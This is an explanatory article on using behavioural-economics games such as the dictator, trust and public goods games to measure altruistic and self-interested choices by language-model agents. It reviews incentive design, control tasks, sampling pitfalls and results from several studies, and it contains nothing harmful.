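# Tracking altruistic and self-interested behaviour in AI agents with behavioural economics experiments

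## What the games measure and what kind of subject an AI agent is

Behavioural economists study how people weigh their own gain against other people's by watching them make choices with money at stake. Participants divide a sum with a stranger, pay into a common pool, or decide whether to cooperate with someone who could exploit them. These choices reveal what economists call social preferences, which Camerer and Fehr define in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* as how people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. They use "preferences" to refer to choices, so the word need not imply feeling. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same games with AI agents, meaning here systems built on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. The games need only written instructions and a written answer, so researchers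 can give each new model the same test and see whether generosity and self-interest rise, fall or change form.

### The five basic games

Each game yields a definite prediction for a player who cares only about their own payoff, and departures from that prediction are the raw data. These departures are hard to interpret in every game because several motives can produce the same one.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say $10, and chooses how much to give to another player. A self-interested dictator gives nothing. Because the recipient cannot respond, neither fear of retaliation nor hope of a return favour can explain a gift, so economists usually read it as altruism. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, point out that dislike of inequality or compliance with a norm of sharing may also play a role. Levitt and List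 (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, add that people probably give more when they know an experimenter is recording their choices.

In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the proposer's offer. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder accepts, they leave with $8 and $2; if the responder rejects, both leave with nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who anticipates this offers the smallest amount possible. A higher offer could be altruistic or self-interested, because the proposer may expect a low one to be rejected. For example, offering $4 earns the proposer the most money against someone who turns down anything less. Rejecting an offer costs both players money, and economists interpret it as punishment for unfairness or as aversion to getting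 less than the other player.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion, which Bartoš and Levely call the dominant framework, shows how far a dislike of gaps can go towards explaining both games. A player's utility is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own payoff, y is the other player's, a is the weight on being behind and b the usually smaller weight on being ahead. A responder who accepts an offer of s dollars out of 10, with s below 5, gets s − a(10 − 2s); rejecting gives zero. Such a responder rejects any offer below 10a/(1 + 2a), which is $2.50 when a is 0.5. In the dictator game each dollar passed costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a dictator with b above 0.5 splits the money evenly and one with b below 0.5 gives nothing. An even split can thus come from a player who puts no weight on the recipient's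 gain as such.

In the standard trust game, both players start with money, say $10 each. If the investor sends $5, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns $7 of the resulting $15, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18, so both gain. But a self-interested trustee returns nothing, an investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both stay at $10. Researchers conventionally treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, although altruism, attitudes to risk, fear of betrayal and a desire to increase the total can all affect it. The trustee's choice is easier to interpret. Levitt and List describe the trustee as a dictator whose endowment came from the investor, with the complication that the trustee may be repaying a kindness.

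The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Levitt and List's notation, slightly simplified, each player earns

e − g + m · G

where e is the player's endowment, g the player's own contribution, G the whole group's contributions and m what each member receives from every dollar in the pool. The dilemma requires m to be less than 1 and m times the number of players to be more than 1. Take four players with $10 each and m = 0.5. A contributed dollar costs its contributor 50 cents net and produces $2 for the group. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with $20; if nobody does, each ends with $10; a lone free rider among three full contributors ends with $25 and leaves them $15 each. Self-interest recommends contributing nothing whatever the others do. People who contribute anyway may be altruistic, may dislike inequality, may be following a norm of fairness, or may be conditional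 cooperators, willing to contribute as long as others do.

With two players and an all-or-nothing contribution, the public goods game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If m is 0.75, each player gets $15 when both contribute and $10 when neither does. When only one contributes, that player gets $7.50 and the other gets $17.50. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used a common version in which players earn 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a defector whose partner cooperates earns 5 and the partner gets 0. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is always in a player's self-interest in a single round.

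Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be altruistic, or it may rest on an expectation that the partner will cooperate too. A language model may also give cooperative-sounding answers whatever the payoffs are. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested for this by adding the harmony game, in which cooperating is also the self-interested move, with five runs per model and condition. An agent whose choices track the payoffs should cooperate consistently in the harmony game, while its choices in the prisoner's dilemma should vary with factors such as the partner's reputation.

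### Altruism as a pattern of choices

Experimenters use "altruism" to mean accepting a cost to oneself that benefits another. In *Altruism across disciplines*, Clavien and Chapuisat (2013) call this behavioural altruism, which requires only that the act benefit others at a cost the agent has no foreseeable way of recouping. They distinguish it from three other notions. Psychological altruism requires that the act be motivated only by a wish to improve others' welfare. Preference altruism requires a preference for others' interests at some cost to oneself, whatever the reason for that preference. Reproductive altruism, the notion used in biology, means permanently lowering one's own fitness while raising that of other organisms, as worker honeybees do.

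Nobody has established whether language models have motives or experiences, so a test that presupposed either could not be applied to them. The behavioural definition of altruism avoids this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains, it gives the agent's psychology no role in deciding whether an act is altruistic. The same entry notes that altruism in the biologists' sense does not require a mind capable of beliefs and desires. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), who proposed tracking AI agents in this way in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, could therefore apply the idea to what they called a "non-living, non-sentient" agent.

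Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, argue that the definition does not fit everyday usage, that a psychological definition fits it better, and that both leave out the word's normative side. Everyday usage is perhaps less uniform than they suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on altruism records a broader sense in which a mother bear who risks her life for her cubs is altruistic, with no implication that she acts for their sake. Still, the objection is a good reason to describe a model's behaviour as altruistic without calling the model an altruist.

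The bigger practical danger is slipping between the two definitions. Clavien and Chapuisat quote a well-known paper by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher that adopts the behavioural definition and then, on the same page, explains the results by people's "altruistic motives". Johnson and Obradovich make a similar slip when they describe "real altruism" as an intentional act. If a model gives a stranger $4 out of $10, the researcher has learned that it did so under certain conditions. Showing that there was an intention requires separate evidence.

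Two parts of the definition constrain the design of a study. The first is the requirement that the agent sacrifice something. Giving something away is hardly a sacrifice for an agent that does not reliably take more over less when nobody else is affected, so researchers include a payoff control task, in which the agent's choice has no consequences for anyone else. The second is the condition about recouping. A gift to an anonymous recipient in a dictator game meets this condition, but cooperation in the second round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma does not, because it may lead the other player to cooperate in the third.

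### Specifying the subject

When testing a language model instead of a person, the experimenter has to put the subject together. The experimenter first chooses a model version, which is a particular release requested from a provider by a fixed name, and then adds a system prompt, which is standing text placed before the conversation that typically sets out a role or rules. The system prompt is part of the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including the game's instructions and any earlier moves.

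Two settings affect how a model answers. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and the temperature setting rescales that distribution. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that a setting below 1 makes the model favour its top candidates even more strongly, while a setting above 1 gives the less likely ones a better chance. At zero, the model picks its top candidate every time. The reasoning setting determines whether the model writes out long working before it answers or answers immediately, which in Foster's experiments meant answering with a single token.

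Small changes to the prompt can greatly change how much a model gives, so a figure for its giving is meaningful only if the prompt is specified. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, divided 100 units in the dictator game. Without a persona, it gave away 46.4% on average. With two persona prompts that differed by one word, it gave 49.1% when cast as generous and 22.1% when cast as selfish.

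Setting the temperature to zero removes chance in principle, but some variation remains in practice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of groups of agents that must jointly reach a target or risk a loss, counted the distinct game records in every ten games played under identical conditions. The average was 5.5 at temperature zero and 6.6 at 0.7. Using temperature zero can also make an experiment less realistic. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cautions that the settings with the steadiest answers may be the least representative of ordinary use.

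### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 participants

Suppose a researcher runs the same dictator game 1,000 times on one model version, each time in a fresh context, and 300 of the replies give nothing. The conventional 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, which is respectable for an estimate of how often this version gives nothing under this prompt and these settings. But all the replies come from the same network with the same training history, and Lin treats them as at best independent draws from one model's output distribution. Counting them as 1,000 participants inflates the sample size and makes the confidence interval too narrow for any broader claim. In a companion article, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to treating one person's responses to 40 sentences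 as the responses of 40 people.

Foster's data show that pooled results can mislead. In one version of a matching game whose payoffs gave no reason to favour either action, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched on picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts, the pooled result was an even split between the two actions. A reader who saw only that total might have thought it came from a population divided between the two actions, or from a model choosing at random.

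Under the usual correction for clustered data, if a researcher collects m replies to each of several wordings, and a share r of the total variation lies between wordings, the effective sample size for a claim about wordings in general is roughly the total number of replies divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With r at 0.5, 100 replies to each of ten wordings are worth about 20 independent replies. More replies to each wording would barely raise that figure, so the researcher would need more wordings. Variation between wordings is common. When the three open-weight models in Foster's study answered without reasoning, tests in 35 of 36 comparisons rejected the hypothesis that the choice probability was the same across twelve presentations of one game, although the presentations differed only in the letters that named the actions and the order in which they were listed.

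### Rounds within a game and tests across versions

"Repeated" has two meanings in this field. In a repeated game, the same players play several rounds and see earlier moves. In repeated administration, a researcher gives the whole test again, on another date or to another model version.

Researchers can use repeated games to measure reciprocity. Affonso told models that they would play ten rounds, showed them the full history before each choice, and calculated how often each one cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. Across the cooperation games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case, with rates of 2.1% and 1.0%. Repeated games can also show whether an agent still cooperates in the last round, when it cannot benefit from its partner's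 later choices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and fell to zero in the tenth, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, and only this last-round cooperation meets the condition that the agent cannot recover what it gives up. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Affonso ran these larger models only once per combination of game and opponent, but noise is unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

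A single average or opening move would have hidden that pattern. Either can also mislead in public goods games. Human contributions typically start high and decline, which Bartoš and Levely attribute to conditional cooperators who aim slightly below the group's average and so pull it down each round. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) followed eleven models through such a game. By the end, seven were contributing more than they had at the start, three were contributing the same amount, and one was contributing less.

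Repeating the games makes the method longitudinal. Each run is one complete administration of a game from a fresh context. A ten-round game counts as one run because every round after the first depends on the earlier ones. Unlike a person, who may remember a test they have taken before, a model in a fresh context carries over nothing from earlier runs, although a later version's training data may include the published results.

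A developer could use such a series to learn whether a change in training has altered how the next version treats other parties, including in ways nobody intended. Affonso considers an organisation that deploys an agent to negotiate contracts or procure supplies, replaces the underlying model, and assumes the agent will behave as before. An evaluator acting for such an organisation would check whether the agent exploits cooperative partners, but also whether it gives away too much, since being generous with a client's money may not serve the client. Johnson and Obradovich asked the more basic question of whether self-interested and altruistic behaviour emerge together as models become more capable.

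To answer these questions, a researcher first decides what the agent stands to gain or lose and uses a payoff control task to check that it takes the larger amount when it has no reason not to. The researcher then chooses games in which altruism and competing explanations predict different moves. Before collecting the main data, the researcher fixes the wordings, the number of runs, the analysis and the size of difference that will count as a change. Each run begins in a fresh context, and the researcher records the details listed in Lin's workflow, including the exact version, date, temperature, full prompts and raw replies. Further runs vary the wording, the order of options and the settings to see whether the result holds, and unfamiliar variants of the games test whether the model is reciting published findings. The researcher gives later versions the same tests, compares the results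 with a human baseline where a suitable one exists, and finally tests whether an agent's choices in the games predict its behaviour in other tasks.

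## The first incentivised test of altruism in language models

In December 2022, Tim Johnson of Willamette University and Nick Obradovich of Project Regeneration had four OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003) play dictator games. They published the results the following month as *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent* (2023). The payoffs were tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charges for its models, and the researchers promised to honour them. If a model's answer earned it 400 tokens, they would buy 400 tokens' worth of its services. It is an open question whether a language model gains anything from such a purchase, but the promise tied each answer to a real expense.

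The payment method came from the same researchers' work on trust. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) told text-davinci-003 that the experimenter would buy X tokens if it wrote "B", or an amount of his choosing between none and 3X if it wrote "A". The model chose "A" in 103 of 110 games with real payoffs and in 26 of 110 when the prompt called the payoffs hypothetical. To check whether the model simply preferred uncertainty or the letter A, the researchers also ran a version in which a randomising device, not a person, would set the uncertain amount. With real payoffs, the model then took the certain option all 110 times.

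That check could not show that the model prefers more tokens to fewer, because X for certain may or may not be better than an unknown amount up to 3X. For the altruism study, Johnson and Obradovich therefore designed a control with one right answer for anyone who wants more tokens. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data, and set the stakes at between 10 and 1,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price for text-davinci-003 at the time, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the stakes were worth between a fiftieth of a cent and two cents, compared with $5.30 to $16.20 in the trust games.

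### The payoff control task

In the control task, the model's answer affected only its own payoff. The model stated how many of the available tokens it would accept (Accept condition) or refuse (Refuse condition). With 400 tokens on offer, a model maximises its payoff by answering 400 in the Accept condition and 0 in the Refuse condition.

The reversal guards against mistaking habits for self-interest. A model that always writes "0" never maximises its payoff in the Accept condition and always does in the Refuse condition. A model that repeats the largest number in its prompt does the opposite. Each maximises its payoff in half of all trials, whereas a model picking at random from the 401 possible numbers would do so about once in 400 trials. Evidence of payoff-seeking therefore requires a model to do well in both conditions, not just beat chance overall.

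Text-davinci-003 maximised in 92% of trials overall, with 856 of 989 usable Accept trials (87%) and 972 of 991 Refuse trials (98%). The other three models each maximised less than half the time. Their results in the table are fitted values at a stake of 500 tokens, taken from the regression equations in Johnson and Obradovich's supplementary materials. The average gifts in the last column also come from those regressions.

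| Model | Usable control replies | Maximised, Accept | Maximised, Refuse | Median share given | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 731 | under 1% | about two thirds | about 0.01 or less | about 0.02 |
| text-babbage-001 | 1,959 | about 37% | under 1% | about 0.01 or less | about 0.21 |
| text-curie-001 | 1,767 | about 2% | about 31% | about 0.01 or less | about 0.18 |
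| text-davinci-003 | 1,980 | 87% | 98% | 0.298 | about 0.30 |

Text-ada-001 and text-curie-001 almost never took everything when asked what they would accept, but often refused nothing when asked what they would refuse. A tendency to write "0" would produce roughly this result. Text-babbage-001 shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that it often copied the largest number. None of the three did this every time, which would have given 100% in one of the two columns, but neither column shows any sign that the size of the payoff affected their answers.

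text-davinci-003 had a milder version of the same problem. Of its 152 failures to maximise, 133 came in the Accept condition, where maximising requires a large number. Its success rate in that condition, as estimated from the regression, rose from about 75% at the smallest stakes to above 90% at the largest. This may not be a response to the incentive, as it might be in people, because the success rate of text-ada-001 also rose significantly with the stakes, and that model failed the control. Something about longer numbers in the prompt could produce the trend in both models.

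Each model completed 991 trials per condition, one for each whole number from 10 to 1,000, for a total of 1,982. Text-davinci-003 gave only two unusable answers in the control task, or 0.1%, while the figure was 1% for text-babbage-001, 11% for text-curie-001 and 63% for text-ada-001. To identify these answers, Johnson and Obradovich read all the responses, wrote automated rules to catch nonsensical or ambiguous ones, and checked the rules' output by hand. They discarded answers that listed a long series of numbers or repeated the prompt in some form. This was reasonable, but a model that repeats the whole prompt may be doing much the same thing as one that repeats only the number in it, and only the second reply is counted as a choice.

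### Why a gift does not count without the control

Johnson and Obradovich treat giving as altruistic only if the agent has first shown that it can pursue its own payoff, since otherwise the gift is not clearly a sacrifice. Biologists can call a worker bee altruistic without first checking that she prefers to have offspring, because they can measure what she gives up by counting offspring, independently of her choices. There is no comparable measure of a token's value to a language model. If giving up tokens is a sacrifice for the model in any sense, its own choices are the most direct evidence of that, so an experimenter has to check them before interpreting a gift.

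Without this step, text-curie-001 would have looked modestly generous, because it gave away about 18% of its tokens on average. But in the control task, it hardly ever took the full amount on offer, even when nobody else stood to gain. Its behaviour doesn't meet the definition of altruism, because either tokens had no influence on its choices, so it sacrificed nothing, or the numbers it produced had little to do with the question.

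A model that passes the control and then gives has behaved altruistically, and one that passes and keeps everything has behaved selfishly. If a model fails, its gifts don't show whether it was altruistic or selfish, whatever their size. The tiny median gifts of the three weaker models are therefore no evidence that those models were selfish.

### What the models gave

In the dictator games, each model divided tokens between itself and another AI model, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The median share that text-davinci-003 gave was 0.298, or about 30 of every 100 tokens. Johnson and Obradovich describe this as similar to the rates at which people share with each other. The median for each of the other three models was about 0.01 or less.

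The medians exaggerate the contrast. According to Johnson and Obradovich's supplementary materials, the weaker models' gifts clustered near nothing and near everything. Unlike a median, an average depends on how large the gifts in the upper half are, and on average text-babbage-001 gave 21% and text-davinci-003 gave 30%. For gifts clustered at the extremes to average 21%, about one in five must have been close to the entire endowment. Since text-babbage-001 also tended to produce the largest number in the Accept condition, copying is a more likely explanation for these large gifts than occasional extreme generosity. Anyone repeating the test should publish the whole distribution, because neither the median nor the average shows this clustering.

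Most of the unusable replies again came from the weakest model, text-ada-001. The dictator-game regressions include 1,840 of its replies, compared with 4,457 from text-babbage-001, 4,702 from text-curie-001 and 4,946 from text-davinci-003.

Text-davinci-003's median gift was between 0.32 and 0.36 of the endowment when the recipient was another AI model, 0.237 when it was a charity and 0.224 when it was the experimenter. In regressions comparing gifts to AI and human recipients, the difference was statistically significant only for text-davinci-003 (p < 0.001). This is evidence that its answers depended on what the prompt described, because a model that always named about 30% of any number in the prompt would give every recipient the same share.

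The result is much weaker evidence that the model favoured its own kind. The experimenter was also paying for the tokens, so a gift to him returned money to its source. The charity was anonymous, so the model could not tell what a donation would accomplish. The model may have preferred AI recipients, or it may have been both reluctant to return money to its source and cautious about an unknown charity. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) later varied the recipient more carefully and found that two of five recent models showed more regard for models of their own family than for others.

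The p-value also applies only to these prompts and this one model, which Johnson and Obradovich had counted as a single participant (n = 1) in the trust study. The gap between recipients might disappear if the charity were described differently.

### A game with no option to give nothing

The dictator prompt asked for a number between 1 and X, where X was the endowment. This range excluded zero, the self-interested choice in the standard game. The most selfish answer allowed was 1, which the weaker models often gave.

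These one-token gifts are hard to interpret because the model could have chosen the most selfish option the rules allowed or copied the first number in the range. They also distort the shares, since one token is 10% of an endowment of 10 but 0.1% of an endowment of 1,000. A model that always answers "1" therefore appears a hundred times more generous at the lowest stake than at the highest. Its median share over the full range of stakes would be about 0.002.

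The one-token minimum cannot account for text-davinci-003's gifts, because its median share amounts to roughly 150 tokens at a typical endowment of 500. But a range that starts at 1 implies that the model will give something, and that may have served as a cue. The size of any such effect is unknown. More recent designs avoid the problem by making zero an explicit option. For example, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave each model between $5 and $15, listed every whole-dollar gift it could make, starting with $0, and used several wordings of the question.

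The trust study suggests that such details can matter a good deal for this model. Johnson and Obradovich ran that experiment twice, the second time with more uniform wording across conditions and with automated queries instead of ones entered by hand. The share of trusting choices with real payoffs fell from 94% to 70%, while the share with hypothetical payoffs rose from 24% to 41%. Real payoffs still produced more trust, but the gap shrank from 70 percentage points to 29. The altruism study had no hypothetical condition, so it cannot show whether the promise to buy tokens changed the gifts. If modest changes in procedure can move trust by that much, the figure of 0.298 should be read as this model's result for one form of the question.

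The dictator game would be a stronger test if it reversed the question, as the control task does. An experimenter could ask how many of 100 tokens the model gives in half the trials, and how many it keeps in the other half. A model that consistently gives 30% would answer about 30 to the first question and 70 to the second. A model that answers 30 only because the number sounds reasonable would answer 30 to both, and so appear to give away 70% in the trials about keeping.

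### What passing the control leaves open

The control shows that text-davinci-003 could work out which answer brought more tokens and usually gave that answer. It does not show whether the model was inclined to acquire tokens. Characters in text written by people often take more when more is on offer, so a model trained to continue such text could give the maximising answer just because that is the likely continuation.

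A model could also pass because of the words "accept" and "refuse". An agreeable model would naturally accept everything it is offered and refuse nothing, which would maximise its payoff in both conditions. One remedy would be to add trials in which the polite answer and the profitable answer differ, such as asking the model to choose between two neutrally labelled payoffs or to state a price it will be charged. If the model still chose the profitable answer, agreeableness would be a poor explanation.

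The control is still useful despite these doubts. Its main purpose is to exclude models whose numbers are not consistently related to their payoffs, and it excluded three of the four. It also remains true, as a description of behaviour, that text-davinci-003 usually took the larger payoff when it was alone and gave a substantial part away when there was a recipient.

### Four models are not a time series

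Johnson and Obradovich found that the most sophisticated of their models was both the best at maximising its payoff and the most generous. This is very weak evidence that self-interested and altruistic behaviour develop together as models become more capable. Three of the models failed the control, which leaves only one interpretable measurement of altruism, and a single measurement cannot show how altruism changes with capability.

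Even if all four models had passed, they would still have differed in much more than capability. Text-davinci-003 was much larger than the others and had a different lineage. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces it to code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary text. OpenAI had also refined text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. For text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, OpenAI instead used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here human-written demonstrations and outputs that human raters had given top marks. If raters liked answers that favoured sharing, reinforcement learning could have made text-davinci-003 more generous even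 if its size and general ability had no effect.

A closer comparison was available at the time, because OpenAI still offered text-davinci-002, the direct predecessor of text-davinci-003. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the two models differed mainly in the last stage of training. A difference in giving between them would have been far more informative than the difference between text-davinci-003 and text-ada-001, which differed in nearly every respect.

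Johnson and Obradovich proposed repeating the test on future agents, and did not intend their results from four models in one month to be conclusive. Their earlier trust article described using repeated tests to follow one agent as its developer updates it with new data, and to compare different agents. The altruism test suits both uses because it is inexpensive, runs automatically and measures both self-interest and giving. For example, if giving fell while success in the control task stayed constant, that would suggest a change in how the model treats others rather than in how well it understands the task.

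That series can no longer start with new data from the original models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down all four on 4 January 2024, about a year after the study appeared, so nobody can now test whether text-davinci-003 would give less if the dictator prompt included zero. The replacement OpenAI recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was itself scheduled to shut down on 28 September 2026.

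Johnson and Obradovich released their raw data and the code that sent the queries, so a researcher can put the original questions to a current model and compare its answers with those from 2022. It makes sense to run a corrected version as well. Keeping the original wording makes the comparison with text-davinci-003 fair, and comparing the newer model's answers to the two wordings shows how much the missing zero affects that model.

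## Giving an AI agent something to gain or lose

Johnson and Obradovich spent real money on their models' choices because economists distrust choices that cost nothing. A person dividing an imaginary $10 can look generous without giving up any money. The usual justification for paying participants goes further and comes from Vernon Smith's induced value theory, which he set out in *Experimental economics* (1976). Some of the theory's conditions are easy to meet with a language model, but meeting them doesn't show what economists take it to show in people.

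### Why economists pay people

Smith wanted to test theories of markets, which requires knowing what goods are worth to each trader. His solution was to trade something worthless and promise to buy it back. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the example of a buyer who receives R(q) dollars from the experimenter for acquiring q units at a price of p each. The buyer's utility is

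U(R(q) − pq)

and, if U always rises with money, it is highest where R′(q) = p. The experimenter doesn't need to know U. Suppose the experimenter pays $5 for a buyer's first unit, $4 for the second and $3 for the third. At a price of $3.50, anyone who wants more money buys two units, however much or little they care about a dollar.

Economists usually state three conditions for a reward to work. People must prefer more of it to less when nothing else differs. It must depend on their choices in a way they understand, which rules out a flat fee for turning up. It must also matter more to them than the other things at stake, such as the tedium of calculating.

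Altruism experiments fit this theory awkwardly. Smith treated altruism and envy as disturbances, which experimenters can usually control by telling participants only their own rewards. A dictator game measures concern for the other player, so the experimenter discloses that player's payoff. Payment therefore has the narrower purpose of giving each gift a known cost. It should outweigh boredom or a wish to please the experimenter, but it needn't outweigh concern for the recipient.

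### Whether the conditions hold for a language model

People want money because they can spend it after the experiment. A model that answers one question in a fresh context has no obvious chance to spend money later. The payoff control task tests whether the model chooses the larger amount anyway, but recent models often do so even when the payoff has no use.

The clearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It asked nine models to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. The tokens were abstract units with no exchange value, unlike the ones Johnson and Obradovich promised to buy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the guaranteed amount when that amount was between nine and ten tokens, about where an agent maximising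 its expected number of tokens would switch. It treated the tokens as worth maximising even though nobody had given them a value, so a model can satisfy the first condition just by doing the arithmetic.

With some payoffs, more isn't clearly better. In one scenario, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice about how many decisions they could make without human review. In one of the published replies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decision-making "for its own sake". In a dictator game with autonomy as the payoff, a model might give autonomy away because it had no use for it, or because its training had made it wary of accepting it, and in either case it wouldn't be sacrificing much. Compute could raise the same problem.

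The second condition, that rewards depend on choices, is easy to write into a prompt, but the model usually can't check whether it is true. In a single-round game, the model answers before any payment is made, so only the promise of payment can affect its choice. Two sets of runs with the same prompt and settings should give the same distribution of answers whether or not the experimenter eventually pays. People also choose before they are paid, but they may have taken part in earlier experiments or know that the laboratory pays as promised.

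Researchers disagree about whether to include a hypothetical payment scheme. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve published experiments, of which four included one, six did not, and two used one for only some tasks. It also quotes a model that declined to take part, saying it could not "accept tokens as payment".

The third condition is the hardest to assess. The usual worry about human participants is boredom, which a model doesn't feel. But its training may favour answers that sound fair or helpful. Researchers can state a larger sum in the prompt at no extra cost, but nobody knows what stated sum, if any, would outweigh that training.

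Some researchers avoid the problem by giving models instructions instead of payment. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), people and models had to match another participant's answer, for example by naming the same city. The people received a participation fee, while the models were offered no money because "they were trained to follow instructions". This is sensible in a coordination game, where players share a goal and the experiment measures how well they reach it. But in a dictator game, telling a model to maximise its own payoff would determine how selfishly it behaves, which is what the experiment is supposed to measure.

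Promising a model a payment it never receives resembles what Smith called role-playing, in which participants act as if their profits were real. He thought this could be informative, but warned that the results were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task. Much of the evidence on language models varies in these ways.

### The available payoffs

No payoff solves all of these problems, and the choice depends partly on which one would do the most damage to the study.

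| Payoff | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Free, and involves no promise that could be broken | Giving them away may cost nothing |
| Stated money | Closest to the human experiments | False if nobody pays, and invites the model to answer as an imagined person |
| Purchased tokens | Cheap, and a real expense for the experimenter | The money goes to the developer |
| Compute for later runs | Could improve the model's later work | The run that made the choice has ended, and the model may be wary of acquiring resources |
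| Transfer to a charity or person | Somebody really benefits | The model gives up nothing unless the share it keeps also has a use |
| Budget for the agent's own later task | The agent meets the loss in the same run, and the experimenter can measure it | Poor planning can look like generosity |

Purchased tokens are awkward for a study that follows models over time because their price differs between models. A researcher can hold either the number of tokens or their dollar value constant, but not both. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 and $1.25 for GPT-5.4 Nano. At those prices, an offer of 1,000 GPT-5.4 tokens was worth twelve times as much as an offer of 1,000 GPT-5.4 Nano tokens.

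Transferring money to a charity is the easiest way to make a model's gift real, but it doesn't give the model anything to gain by keeping money. If a model gives $4 out of $10 to a charity and the remaining $6 stays in the experimenter's account, the model has chosen between helping a charity and helping nobody in particular. An agent that cared even slightly about the charity would then have an obvious reason to give everything away. The experimenter should therefore commit the other $6 to a stated use as well, such as compute for the model's later runs.

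A working budget comes closest to giving the agent a loss that doesn't depend on how much it values money. Suppose an agent has 40,000 tokens to finish a programming task, and a second agent asks for some of them. The experimenter first runs the task at several budgets without the second agent. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with 40,000 tokens and 60% with 30,000, giving away 10,000 lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. The researcher can measure this loss independently of the agent's choices, as with a worker bee's forgone offspring. The agent may still give too much because it underestimates how many tokens the task needs, so the experimenter should tell it the success rates. A bigger difficulty is that the task usually belongs to somebody else.

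### Whose gain counts

"You receive $6" is clear to a person, but in a prompt to an AI agent, "you" could mean the model, the run producing the answer, the developer, or the user the agent is working for. When Johnson and Obradovich bought the tokens that runs had earned, the revenue went to OpenAI. Those runs were already over, and the models were no better off in any way that an outsider could measure.

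Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models choose differently depending on who they are told will receive the tokens: the model itself, a human, or another AI system. For each model, they found the certain amount it valued the same as the gamble. A lower amount means more caution. Because the certain amounts were whole numbers, a model maximising its expected tokens typically scores about 9.5. Five of the nine models treated at least one beneficiary differently.

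| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing on behalf of a human. They may have been estimating what a typical person would want, as the prompts asked them to. These choices are about risk and don't directly measure generosity, but a dictator game that doesn't specify who benefits from the kept share omits a detail that changes how at least some models behave.

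The distinction matters most when an agent acts for a user. Suppose a user gives an agent $100 to buy a used bicycle, and the agent pays $80 to a seller who would have accepted $60. The seller gains $20 at the user's expense, so the agent's behaviour doesn't meet the definition of altruism. It could be a favour the user would approve of, a failure to negotiate, or a breach of the agent's duty. To find out which, a researcher would need to know what the user wanted.

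Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked a representative British sample to rate how appropriate each whole-pound division of £10 was in a dictator game. Half of the 1,153 participants in the analysis read that a person had made the decision, and half read that a person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their personal opinion.

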